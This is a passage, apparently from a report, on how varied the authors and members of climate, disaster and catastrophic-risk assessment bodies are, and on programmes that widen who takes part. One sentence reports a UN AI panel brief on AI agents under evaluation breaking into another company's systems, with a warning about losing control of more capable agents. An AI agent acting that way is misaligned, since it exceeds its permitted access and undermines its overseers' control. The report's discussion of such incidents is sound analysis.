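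Governments have had more visible effects. A chapter on the costs of climate change in the second assessment, in 1995, used estimates in which a death in a rich country counted for about fifteen times as much as one in a poor country. Economists had based these values on what people could pay to avoid risk. Delegates from developing countries objected. The chapter's writers stood by their work, but the summary that governments approved stated that there was no consensus on how to value lives across countries.

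Small island states had campaigned to limit warming to 1.5°C, and the 2015 Paris climate conference invited the IPCC to study that limit. The IPCC probably would not have written the resulting 2018 report without the island states' campaign, however varied its authors were.

The IPCC's 2022 summary on impacts and adaptation named colonialism among the causes of people's vulnerability to climate change, which earlier summaries had not done. Authors proposed the text and governments approved it, so both may deserve credit. Having more authors from the global South may have made this more likely, but social scientists had also been publishing on the subject for years.

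Researchers could test the effect of authorship more directly by using the drafts, reviewers' comments and authors' replies that the IPCC publishes after each report. They could compare chapters on similar topics with different mixes of authors, and trace where new ideas first appeared. This would help to separate the influence of authors from that of reviewers, governments and a growing literature.

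### Reasons for wanting varied authors

If wider authorship changed the content only a little, its value depends on its purpose. *Participant diversity*, a book chapter on how the IPCC selects authors, distinguishes two kinds of reasons for it. The substantive reason is that varied authors produce better knowledge, for example because they notice local evidence that others would miss. The instrumental reason is that they make the reports more credible and so more useful to governments. *(How) Does Diversity Still Matter for the IPCC?* (Standring and Lidskog, 2021) adds a third, "co-productive" logic, in which wider participation can also change which questions people ask and what they accept as relevant knowledge.

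The instrumental reason for widening authorship has been important from the start. Only a few developing countries attended when the IPCC began work in November 1988, and the panel set up a special committee on their participation. Standring told Tandon that the panel's authority depends in large part on its international reach. Like Cremer and Kemp's argument about legitimacy, this reason would hold even if the new authors changed no conclusions.

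Legitimacy is difficult to measure, and the IPCC's varied authorship did not stop the United States from withdrawing. But governments that dispute almost everything else about climate policy still negotiate over the IPCC's reports, which they would have less reason to do if they thought the reports represented only a few countries. It is unclear how much of that commitment comes from the authors' nationalities, since governments' control over the summaries could explain just as much.

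### Slowness, bargaining and caution

The current dispute over deadlines shows how slow the process can be. Governments have argued since January 2024 over when to publish the seventh assessment's three main reports. A meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 was the sixth in a row to end without a decision, and it also left the panel without a budget, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that on 4 December governments agreed on a 2027 budget but put off the timetable until a March meeting in Singapore. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, said work would continue "under very difficult conditions".

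The disagreement is about whether the reports should be ready for a UN review of climate action that ends in 2028. Delegates in Addis Ababa narrowed the choice to four timetables, which Bomzan (2026) sets out in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*. The fastest would deliver all three reports by September 2028 and the slowest by July 2029.

Poorer countries are on both sides of the dispute over the report timeline. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) lists small island states, the least developed countries and many rich countries among those that want the reports in time for the review. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya are among those resisting. They argue that a longer schedule would protect scientific rigour, ease the burden of reviewing and let more people take part.

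That last argument has some merit, because rushed reviews are hardest on countries with few specialists. It also suits oil exporters, who have other reasons to want the reports to arrive late. An envoy from a Pacific island state called it a "travesty" that a handful of countries kept delaying science the envoy's people needed. Because Southern governments want opposite things, a panel can't satisfy "the Global South" by adding Southern members.

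Most of this delay comes from bargaining between governments, not from the variety of the authors. A scientific body could follow the IPCC's rules for selecting authors without letting governments approve each line. It would work faster, but governments would find its conclusions easier to ignore. Wider review also takes authors' time. Emilio Lèbre La Rovere, a Brazilian scientist who worked on three assessments, told Tandon that a 200-page report can attract 1,000 pages of comments, which the authors have to answer one by one.

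Critics also accuse the IPCC of being too cautious about extreme outcomes, which would be a serious fault if researchers used it as a model for studying catastrophe. Kemp and colleagues blame this partly on the need for consensus. *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) puts more weight on scientists' own habits of restraint. The fourth assessment, for example, projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. It left out possible rapid changes in ice-sheet flow, which scientists did not yet know how to estimate, so a reader who saw only the range could easily have taken 59 centimetres for the worst case.

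Burgess and colleagues think the IPCC has the opposite fault, because its reports rely so much on implausibly high emissions scenarios. The variety of the authors is unlikely to have caused either fault. The sea-level range dates from 2007, when the authors were less varied than they are now, and scientists learn restraint in their training. Adding authors from more countries would not remove that habit if they had all trained the same way.

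## What disaster-risk assessment and UN expert panels offer

The United Nations now has two expert panels that, like the IPCC, could serve as models for assessing global dangers. One has 21 members and covers the effects of nuclear war, and the other has 40 and covers AI. Both have members from every region and include nearly as many women as men. A body that assessed catastrophic risk could copy their selection rules more easily than the IPCC's system of hundreds of authors. Disaster researchers have more experience of using local knowledge, but some of them say outsiders dominate their field too.

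### Disaster assessment

The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) has published its *Global Assessment Report* since 2009, usually every two or three years. UNDRR staff coordinate the report and commission papers from outside researchers, and the regional offices publish their own assessments.

Governments and local researchers contribute to disaster-risk assessment partly by recording losses. A network of Latin American researchers who worked close to the disasters developed the DesInventar system in the 1990s, and many countries use it to keep these records. EM-DAT, a widely used international database based in Belgium, includes an event only if it passes a threshold, such as ten deaths or an appeal for international help. DesInventar has no minimum, so it also covers a landslide that destroys three houses. Small events like this account for a large share of the damage in many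 poorer countries.

Existential risk researchers can't copy this method, because no loss database contains a global catastrophe. But they could use those databases' records to study how towns cope with repeated shocks and when they stop coping, which affects how far a larger disaster would spread.

Rich countries pay for much of this work. UNDRR's *GAR Special Report 2023 Mapping Resilience for the Sustainable Development Goals* (2023) acknowledges funding from Sweden, Japan, Norway, Switzerland, Finland, Germany and the United States. This funding alone doesn't show that the donors influenced the content.

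Disaster researchers have criticised their own field for its dependence on outsiders. *Power, Prestige and Forgotten Values*, a 2019 manifesto, objects to research agendas set elsewhere and calls for local researchers to take the lead. For example, a European team might fly in after an earthquake, hire local academics to translate and collect data, and write the papers itself. Existential risk institutes could easily do the same. If they adopted disaster research methods without changing who leads the projects, they would study more of the world but might remain just as homogeneous.

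### The briefing on hazards that escalate

The two fields have already worked together. UNDRR and the International Science Council, which represents scientific organisations around the world, compiled a list of 302 hazards, including 88 biological hazards, 60 related to weather and water, and eight societal ones. For the UNDRR briefing *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), researchers from both fields asked which of the 302 could grow into a global or existential catastrophe.

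The seven authors worked in Switzerland, France and Britain. Two were from the Cambridge centre and two from the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Swiss organisation that also paid for the survey and literature review. The authors thanked 21 experts for comments and named three reviewers, including the Ugandan geographer Shuaib Lwasa and the Colombian engineer Omar-Darío Cardona. So people in Western Europe wrote the text and Southern experts commented on it, which is close to the arrangement the manifesto criticises.

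The survey reached further. The team sent it to specialists in all eight types of hazard, through expert groups linked to UNDRR, and used 254 of the replies. The ten hazards on which respondents most agreed were:

| Type | Hazards that respondents thought could escalate |
|---|---|
| Geological | Volcanic gases and aerosols |
| Biological | Deadly pandemics; antimicrobial resistance; harmful algal blooms |
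| Technological | Nuclear weapons and nuclear winter; radiation; infrastructure disruption; failures or attacks involving internet-connected devices |
| Social | International armed conflict; environmental damage from conflict |

Some of these hazards, such as algal blooms and antimicrobial resistance, rarely appear on existential risk researchers' lists. Disaster specialists may have noticed something new, but the scoring method could also explain the difference. Stauffer and colleagues ranked hazards by the share of people who said a hazard could escalate, counting only those who gave an opinion. International armed conflict scored 100% because all 26 said yes. Flash floods scored 49%, with 38 saying yes and 39 saying no.

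The score measures agreement, not how likely or severe a catastrophe would be. It is also unreliable for hazards that few people rated. The team excluded hazards with fewer than five responses, so five yes answers were enough for a score of 100%. Even if only 55% of all specialists thought a hazard could escalate, five chosen at random would all say yes about 5% of the time (0.55<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.05). With dozens of obscure hazards on the list, a few could score highly by chance.

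Respondents also named climate change and AI, two dangers missing from the original list. This is some evidence that disaster specialists share the existential risk field's main concerns. The evidence is not fully independent, because the survey used the field's own framing of catastrophe, and Sundaram and Mani, who reviewed the field's literature for the project, also co-wrote the briefing.

Disaster research's main contribution was a way to classify climate change and AI. The briefing treats both as drivers, which create or worsen many other hazards and make societies more vulnerable to them. AI might help someone design a pathogen, speed up a military crisis or weaken trust in public warnings. A researcher who asks only whether AI could kill everyone directly may leave out all three.

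Because the team studied how disasters escalate, they could also learn from past events that were not global catastrophes. They used the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014–16, which killed more than 11,000 people, to illustrate slow recognition and weak surveillance, and the Fukushima nuclear accident to illustrate poor coordination. Based on such cases, they recommended looking for "circuit-breaker" actions that could stop a disaster from growing.

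However, the team applied only part of the disaster-research approach. They started with hazards, partly because most of the existential risk literature does, and wrote much less about which people would be exposed or why. Someone who began with a poor coastal city that imports most of its food might have produced a different list.

### Three expert bodies

The UN panels on nuclear war and AI have formal rules about balance. The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, gives governments a smaller role, through an advisory panel.

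| | Panel on nuclear war | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Physical and social effects of a nuclear war, from days to decades afterwards | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to manage them |
| Selection | Public call and nominations; the Secretary-General appoints | Open call; the Secretary-General proposes and the General Assembly appoints | Governments and international organisations nominate advisers to an expert-led report |
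| Regions | Europe 5, Asia 6, North America 3, Latin America 3, Africa 2, Oceania 2 | All five UN regions; at most two members per nationality | Advisers from more than 30 countries and organisations |
| Women | Probably 9 or 10 of 21 | 19 of 40 | – |
| Disciplines | Mostly natural sciences and medicine | Technical AI, safety, policy and ethics | AI and related fields |
| Output in 2026 | None yet; report due in 2027 | Preliminary report in July, brief in September | Second edition in February |

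The regional figures for the nuclear panel are based on where members work, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War*, and count Turkey and Saudi Arabia in Asia. The number of women is estimated from members' names. Eight of the 21 members (38%) work in low- or middle-income countries, close to the 42% of current IPCC authors who work in the Global South.

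The announcement of the UN panel on the effects of nuclear war lists no member with a post at an existential risk institute. The members include atmospheric scientists in Nigeria and New Zealand, an animal scientist in South Africa, a supply chain specialist in Austria, and Masao Tomonaga, a Japanese doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki. An animal scientist might ask what livestock would eat after a nuclear war. The panel must also hear from affected communities, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page by the UN's disarmament office.

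The panel has fewer social scientists. Its mandate covers the effects of nuclear war on society, but judging by the jobs they hold, only a handful of members mainly study how people, governments or economies behave. The panel may therefore estimate harvest losses more convincingly than the chance that governments would share the remaining food.

The panel's report will allow a rough test of whether a varied membership changes an assessment. Researchers could compare it with the UN's last broad study of the subject, published in 1988, and trace which members or outside groups raised the questions that only the new report covers. Better climate models will explain some of the differences, but not an addition such as a chapter on people who live near test sites.

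The UN's AI panel had far more candidates per place than the IPCC. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for its 40 places, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, or about 65 for each place. The IPCC had fewer than six nominees for each author of its current assessment. With so many applicants, selectors can balance regions and genders without running out of qualified people. Applicants didn't need a government nomination, although the selectors did consider nominations from member states.

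The panel has also worked quickly. The General Assembly appointed its members on 12 February 2026, and they released a preliminary report on 1 July that covered seven areas, from the economy to child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In September the panel published a brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The brief warned that stopping the agents did not prove that people could control more capable ones. The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings, so the panel avoids one of the main causes of delay at the IPCC.

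The panel's broad membership has not prevented disputes about its report. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the definition of AI the 40 experts agreed on leaves out the people who develop and train it. Elsewhere in the report, the panel blames harm mainly on decisions about design and deployment. Salvaggio attributes the definition to an apparent attempt at neutrality. If that is right, a varied group may sometimes reach agreement by avoiding the points its members disagree on, as a uniform group can.

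It also hasn't satisfied every government. The United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments, and UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports an objection that the panel goes beyond the UN's mandate. The nuclear panel met opposition before it had any members. In the committee vote that approved it, 144 states voted in favour, France, Russia and Britain voted against, and most other nuclear-armed states abstained, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024). China voted in favour. The governments with the most control over a danger may be the least willing to let others assess it, regardless of who the assessors are.

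Panels with varied members can also share the same few leaders. Yoshua Bengio, the chair of the International AI Safety Report, also co-chairs the UN's AI panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. His experience probably helps both bodies, but his role in both makes them less independent. If they agree about a risk, their judgements are not entirely separate.

### A single assessment of catastrophic risk

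Jehn and colleagues propose that existential risk researchers learn from the IPCC and produce regular assessment reports. These would combine findings from different parts of the field and identify subjects that need more work. They also recommend copying disaster researchers' regular meetings with practitioners, shared frameworks and links to national agencies. They describe the proposal in only a few sentences and do not say who would appoint the reports' authors, pay them or receive the reports.

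Others have already attempted broad assessments. A 2022 US law led the research organisation RAND to assess six dangers to the United States: AI, asteroids and comets, abrupt climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. In October 2026, a commission of 37 experts convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* compared 17 threats to health across 204 countries and territories. Nuclear war and malicious use of AI ranked highest (Benton, 2026, *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100*).

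The Lancet commission measured each threat in disability-adjusted life years, which combine years lost to early death with years lived in poor health. It counted only the years from 2025 to 2100, so its results leave out people who would have lived later. Longtermists would object to that limit, though many other people would find it sensible. Any comparison of catastrophes requires a choice about how far ahead to count, and a panel with varied moral views would be more likely to publish results for several time limits than to treat one as obvious.

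The size of the panel would depend on what it assessed. If it covered only the 1,105 documents that Jehn and colleagues kept, a team as large as the IPCC's would have fewer than two documents per author. A panel of 20 to 40 people would suit that literature better. The panel could also assess work that never uses the field's terms, such as studies of famine, epidemics and the fires that follow a nuclear attack. That would give it much more evidence and many more potential members.

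The wider scope would also make regional balance possible. A panel that required publications on existential risk would find very few African candidates. The nuclear panel avoided this problem by choosing people who understood something a war would damage, such as crops, livestock or public health.

If this field adopted the AI panel's limit of two members per nationality, Americans and Britons could fill at most four of 40 places, or 10%, although authors based in the US and UK write around 60% of the literature. Some leading specialists would have to contribute as reviewers instead of members. The limit would still allow a panel made up mostly of people who had moved to Oxford or California, so the selectors should also consider where members work.

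The nomination process is the easiest part of the UN panels' design to copy. Both panels combined government nominations with a public call, so a scientist whose ministry ignored the invitation could still apply. A catastrophic-risk panel should do the same, and might need to advertise well beyond the field's own forums to attract enough applicants.

Open review is harder for catastrophic risk than for climate change, because some details could help someone cause a disaster. In 2011 two research groups made strains of H5N1 bird flu that spread more easily between mammals, and scientists argued over whether the work was too dangerous. The IPCC lets any expert who registers review its drafts, but a panel on catastrophic risk could not safely do that with a chapter on how to make a virus more contagious.

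One solution is to keep dangerous details out of the report. The nuclear panel studies what happens after a war, so it has little need to discuss how to build a bomb. A wider panel could likewise publish its work on food supplies, hospitals and recovery, and have a small group of vetted reviewers check anything more sensitive. But vetting would probably favour people with security clearances or contacts in rich countries' governments, so the most sensitive chapters might have the least varied reviewers unless the panel paid to train and vet specialists from elsewhere.

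The lack of a treaty on catastrophic risk need not prevent governments from setting up an expert panel on it. The IPCC began work in 1988, four years before governments adopted the UN climate convention, and the General Assembly created the panels on nuclear war and AI by resolution. A treaty does give an assessment a regular audience, but an annual meeting of governments serves that purpose for the AI panel. The next meeting will be in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the AI institute that Bengio founded.

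A panel on catastrophic risk has no such meeting to report to. In the 2024 Pact for the Future, governments mentioned existential risks and supported global action on long-term dangers, but Jehn and colleagues found in 2025 that they had done little to carry this out. Most national agencies deal with one kind of hazard, so a report covering all hazards might have no obvious reader. UNDRR could be a suitable host for the panel because it already has regional offices, contacts in national disaster agencies and a list of hazards, but it has less influence over the defence ministries and technology companies that control some of the worst dangers.

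## Efforts to bring in other regions, groups and disciplines

Regional organisations, fellowships, mentoring schemes and conferences have brought in some people whom the field's older institutes rarely reach. Organisers mostly report how many people took part and how much they liked it. None of the main programmes appears to have compared its participants with similar people who did not take part. Donors increasingly favour work on AI, so new groups in Latin America and Africa may study the same risk as the older ones.

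### Regional organisations

The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG), formerly Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, drafts policy proposals for Spanish-speaking countries and connects officials with experts. It began work in February 2023, according to Torres, Ulloa and colleagues (2023), in *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG) Recap 2023*.

In its review of 2024, ORCG lists four subjects: AI, pandemics, food supply after a catastrophe, and risk management. The older institutes study all of these too, but ORCG studies them in places those institutes seldom consider. Its researchers surveyed biosafety professionals in nine Latin American countries, whose top priorities were training and stronger regulation. The researchers also modelled a nuclear winter in Argentina and found that the country would face famine without preparation, but could feed itself and still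 export food to its neighbours if its food system adapted in time. Researchers in Cambridge could have built the same model, but they would have been less likely to choose Argentina or to know which officials to show it to.

Funding has since pushed ORCG towards the field's usual priorities. In a later appeal, it said it had funding for AI governance but might have to stop everything else unless it raised at least $55,000 within a month. The projects at risk included a campaign to get nuclear winter into Brazil's national risk plan ($50,000–85,000) and a biosecurity workshop in Mexico ($38,000–78,000). Much of the AI work in 2024, by contrast, was about European law and European supercomputers. A regional organisation that relies on the same donors as the older institutes may therefore end up with similar priorities, even if its staff would prefer others.

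The ILINA Program in Kenya trains African students and recent graduates. In 2024 it covered animal welfare as well as catastrophic risk. The AI governance topics in its *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* are all about preventing catastrophe. One is how to make governments in the Global South more concerned about existential risk from AI, which assumes that the field's main worry is justified. Another is what influence those governments have over how companies develop AI, a question that researchers in Oxford or Berkeley have had less reason to ask. In 2026 ILINA published a preprint, co-written by the AI policy researcher Chinasa Okolo, on whether Africa needs its own AI safety tests.

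Other African researchers focus on different problems. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) emphasises mass job losses and the manipulation of public opinion. It recommends an African AI safety institute, a yearly African Union forum and tests in more than 25 African languages. Only 26.8% of the African states it measured had done anything concrete about the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) finds that African governments present AI mainly as a means of development and that their writing on safety mostly concerns near-term harms.

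ILINA's topics are closer to the field's than these are, probably because it looks for people who want to work on catastrophic risk. Such a programme brings more nationalities into the field, but it may do much less to broaden what researchers worry about.

### Fellowships and mentoring

Several programmes try to remove practical barriers to entry. AI Safety South Africa's *Fund a fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* presents Cape Town as a cheaper base than Britain or the United States, and as open to researchers who struggle to get visas for either country. The fellows worked with mentors at MIT, Oxford, Carnegie Mellon and Google DeepMind. The ILINA Program's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* asks donors to fund stipends closer to those of other fellowships.

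The Black in AI Safety and Ethics (BASE) fellowship is remote, so fellows don't have to move. Its spring round was also part-time, according to *Black in AI Safety and Ethics (BASE) Fellowship* (Ogar, 2025). Opportunities for Youth (2026) advertised another round for September to December.

Magnify Mentoring helps people who lack contacts. Kathryn Mecrow-Flynn and Catherine Low founded it in 2019 as WANBAM, for women, non-binary people and trans people, and it later opened some rounds to other underrepresented groups. Mecrow-Flynn reports the results for 2024–25 in *Magnify Mentoring* (KMF, 2025).

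| Programme | Format | Scale | Stated cost | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cape Town fellowship | Three months in person | Over 1,000 applicants; money for six fellows at the time of the appeal | $20,500 per fellow | Research posters; the director calls it "a great success" |
| ILINA fellowship | Governance or technical research | – | $12,000 stipend per fellow | Former participants have joined leading fellowships and AI governance groups |
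| BASE fellowship | 12–13 weeks, remote | Two rounds in 2026 | – | – |
| Magnify Mentoring | 60–90 minutes a month for six months | 203 mentees in 51 countries | – | 24 changes of plan and 10 accelerated plans among survey respondents |

Magnify gives each mentee only six to nine hours of advice, so the programme might be worthwhile even if its effect is small. The 24 mentees who changed their plans were about 12% of that year's total. But people often look for a mentor when they are already thinking of changing career, so some would have done so anyway. Mentees rate the programme 8.87 out of 10 on average, which shows that they value it but doesn't show that it changed their careers.

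In one early round, 40% of Magnify's 120 mentees were people of colour, about twice the share in the EA Survey at the time. The programme thus reached people the effective altruism movement often misses, but these figures don't show how many of them went on to study existential risk, since about half the mentees in the round also selected international development as an interest.

The older centres also run fellowships. The Existential Risk Alliance's *ERA:AI Fellowship Summer 2026* fully funded ten weeks in Cambridge and was open to anyone. The Alliance describes the fellowship as "talent-first", and all three tracks concerned AI. Fellows still needed ten free weeks and, in some cases, a visa.

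### Conferences

In the Centre for Effective Altruism's registration data from around 2020, women and non-binary people made up 32–40% of attendees, depending on the event, and non-white people made up 27–49%. The latest breakdown seems to be *Racial and gender demographics at EA Global in 2022*, which covers the movement's main conference series. Women and non-binary people made up 33% of registered attendees, almost the same as their share of that year's EA Survey respondents. People of colour also made up 33% of registered attendees, compared with 22% of survey respondents.

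People of colour were a larger share of applicants (38%) than of attendees. Judging by the figures, they were about a fifth less likely than white applicants to end up registered. Admission decisions, visas and travel costs could all have contributed. Organisers have more control over who speaks, and 43% of speakers and hosts were women or non-binary.

In *History of diversity efforts and trends in EA*, Julia Wise (2025), who worked on the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), describes many other attempts. She reports that CEA paid for many people from poorer countries to attend conferences in 2022, then cut travel grants after FTX collapsed. The effective altruism movement also supports regional conferences, which by 2024 included ones in India, the Philippines and Latin America. These are easier for people in those regions to reach, but they don't create research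 jobs.

Getting people to a first event may be easier than getting them to return. Between 2016 and 2018, a London group found that women were as likely as men to attend once but less likely to come back. Women came to talks and reading groups about as often as men did, but to socials and strategy meetings much less often. A group in Sweden changed its publicity and offered workshops and career coaching, after which more women joined and attended its national conference. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the increase was due to the new approach.

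### Changes to hiring

Employers have tried anonymous applications, trial tasks and direct invitations to candidates from underrepresented groups. Wise reports that some now have more varied staff, though not necessarily in leadership. Several found that hiding names at the first stage did not seem to help more of these candidates get through.

The selection records of MATS, an AI safety fellowship, are the closest thing to a test. For its tenth cohort, in 2026, MATS replaced separate reviews by each mentor's team with a central process that hid some information about applicants. It then compared, by gender, the share of applicants whom mentors judged good enough to admit.

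| Cohort | Men who passed (%) | Women who passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 8.2 | 11.1 |
| Eighth | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Ninth | 9.3 | 10.2 |
| Tenth (partly blinded) | 8.3 | 7.0 |

Across the three earlier cohorts combined, 8.4% of women and 8.1% of men passed. After the change, women did slightly worse than men, but the difference is small enough to be chance. MATS also began using a language model to screen and score applications in the same round, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of hiding information. Still, it gives no sign that the earlier reviewers were holding women back.

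A better test is possible because so many people apply. An organiser with twenty equally good candidates for ten places could choose ten by lottery, then compare how many of the accepted and rejected candidates were doing research two years later. Cape Town had more than 1,000 applicants, so it probably had enough closely matched candidates to try this.

### Programmes that lost funding

Some efforts ended before anyone could learn much from them. Open Philanthropy's scholarship for international students at leading American and British universities ran from 2021 to 2023. The Global Priorities Institute held a funded workshop for students from underrepresented groups in 2023 and has since closed.

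The funds that could support replacements are changing too. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund. A new Transformative AI Fund is replacing the Long-Term Future Fund, with a new team and a different scope. An African AI fellowship may benefit from these changes, but a project on Brazilian food supplies will probably find it harder to get funding.

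### The statement on pluralism

The programmes above mostly bring new people into the existing field, while the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* calls for changes to the field itself. It came out of a four-day workshop organised by the Oxford and Cambridge institutes in May 2023. The 18 signatories include Futerman, Beard, Sandberg, Thorstad, Jehn and the directors of centres at Stanford and Heidelberg. Only Mónica Ulloa Ruiz, of Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, lists an organisation with a Latin American focus, and none of the signatories lists an organisation in Africa or Asia.

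The signatories give four reasons for wanting a more plural field:

- Evidence is so sparse that nobody can show which approach is best, so researchers should hedge by trying several.
- People who disagree may reach ideas that none of them would have had alone.
- Reducing risk often requires political action, and a broader community can build larger coalitions.
- Nobody is certain which ethical views are right, so the field should include people who hold different ones.

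They name six neglected disciplines, including anthropology and peace studies, and want a larger role for people outside the groups usually considered experts. They also want to spread the power to support research beyond a few funders. They admit that these changes would take time and money, require influential people to give up some power, cause more conflict and make it harder to agree quickly on priorities.

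The first two reasons support a variety of methods and assumptions. The signatories say that pluralism also entails more variety in gender, race, class and nationality, but that follows only if people from different backgrounds bring different ideas. The case for coalitions is a better argument for demographic variety, since a group drawn from many countries can approach more governments.

The statement drew sharp criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum, partly for being vague. Futerman conceded that this was a weakness, but said that people with such different views could not otherwise have signed it.

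Another commenter objected that appeals to "diversity" on the forum were attempts to merge effective altruism into left-wing movements. The commenter argued that more diversity could equally mean more Trump supporters, homophobes and people who want China to invade Taiwan, which the signatories presumably did not want. If some kinds of diversity are good and others bad, the commenter said, the signatories needed to give criteria for telling them apart.

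Futerman replied that the statement was about existential risk studies, not effective altruism, and that the signatories disagreed with one another about politics. He agreed that the field has to exclude some people. He would exclude racists, partly because racism stops many other people from taking part, and he trusted a more plural community to work out the harder cases. His answer is reasonable for racists but gives little guidance about, say, a capable researcher who opposes immigration.

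A commenter who knew the Cambridge centre's internal discussions said that its most activist dissenters attract the most outside attention, although many of their colleagues disagree with them, and that they can crowd out quieter dissenters. Openness to unorthodox views may therefore not be enough for quieter people in the field to be heard.

### Conservatives

The critics are right that the effective altruism movement leans heavily to the left. In the 2024 EA Survey, 70% of respondents placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 11.9% in the centre and 4.5% on the right or centre-right, while 7.3% called themselves libertarian. That is nearly 16 people on the left for each one on the right, a far wider imbalance than the survey found by gender or race. The survey covers the movement, so existential risk researchers may differ. A commenter also pointed out that political labels vary by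 country, and that some views on the American centre-left would be centrist in Europe.

When someone asked how the field could attract more conservatives, Futerman said that political variety meant much more than parties or a left-right scale. But he suggested that someone could base an approach to existential risk on the ideas of Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century writer who defended inherited institutions against sudden change. The questioner thought it strange that a statement about building broad coalitions did not mention that almost everyone in the movement probably votes the same way. That criticism is fair by the signatories' own standards, because conservative governments control some of the world's largest arsenals and AI industries.

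Wise's history lists groups for Christians, Muslims, Jews and Buddhists in the movement but none for conservatives, though it is mainly about demographics. Religious groups might bring in some conservatives indirectly, but recruiting more young graduates from elite universities in other countries probably won't.

### The case for hubs

Jehn and colleagues recommend mentoring, regional research hubs, and funding reserved for researchers outside the countries that dominate the field. They also suggest closer links with disciplines that have a better gender balance, and research into why the field is so uniform. They accept that concentrating work in a few specialised organisations makes it easier for researchers to gather, but say that it also makes it hard for people outside the United States and Britain to enter the field.

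The main argument for concentrating people and being very selective is that experienced mentors are scarce. For its tenth cohort, MATS had about 100 mentors and 2,200 applicants, and made about 120 offers. A mentor who takes on someone with little training has less time for someone who could contribute immediately. One commenter on the pluralism statement reluctantly made this point, writing that talent is spread fairly evenly around the world but the chance to develop it isn't, so applicants from rich countries are often better prepared. The commenter also thought that if two people did equally well in selection, the one who had had fewer opportunities was probably more able.

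Urgency strengthens this argument, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous within a few years will see little value in training that takes ten to produce results. Delay also causes problems for employers. One organisation in Wise's history kept its hiring rounds open until it had qualified candidates from underrepresented groups, but stopped because its programmes were struggling without enough staff.

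People also learn from those around them. Even AI Safety South Africa, which wants to spread research beyond the usual cities, wanted 12 to 15 fellows rather than six, so that they could support one another and form a lasting network.

Futerman answered that the field's approach fails even by the standards of selective hiring, because it takes on young people with little experience who mostly think alike and rarely recruits people with deep expertise in other disciplines. He thought donors could have funded fellowships in poorer countries instead of one in Cambridge. His example was the DEGREES Initiative, which he said had built the world's largest geoengineering research team, entirely in developing countries, for what he believed was less than the Cambridge fellowship's budget. The two programmes do different work, so this is not a clean comparison of value for money, but it suggests that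 serious research outside the hubs need not be expensive.

The case for hubs is strongest in technical AI safety, where few people can supervise and many researchers think time is short. It is much weaker in work on food supplies or pandemic response, because universities in many countries already have agronomists and epidemiologists who could mentor, and a plan for Argentina needs people who know Argentine officials. Close contact between researchers can also spread early mistakes, as it does in Zollman's models.

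A hub can also be outside Oxford and California. Cape Town's fellows worked near one another while their mentors stayed in Britain and the United States. Donors who want the benefits of a hub without adding to the existing ones could fund enough places in Cape Town to reach the 12 to 15 its organisers wanted. At $20,500 each, 12 to 15 places would cost about $250,000 to $310,000 a round.
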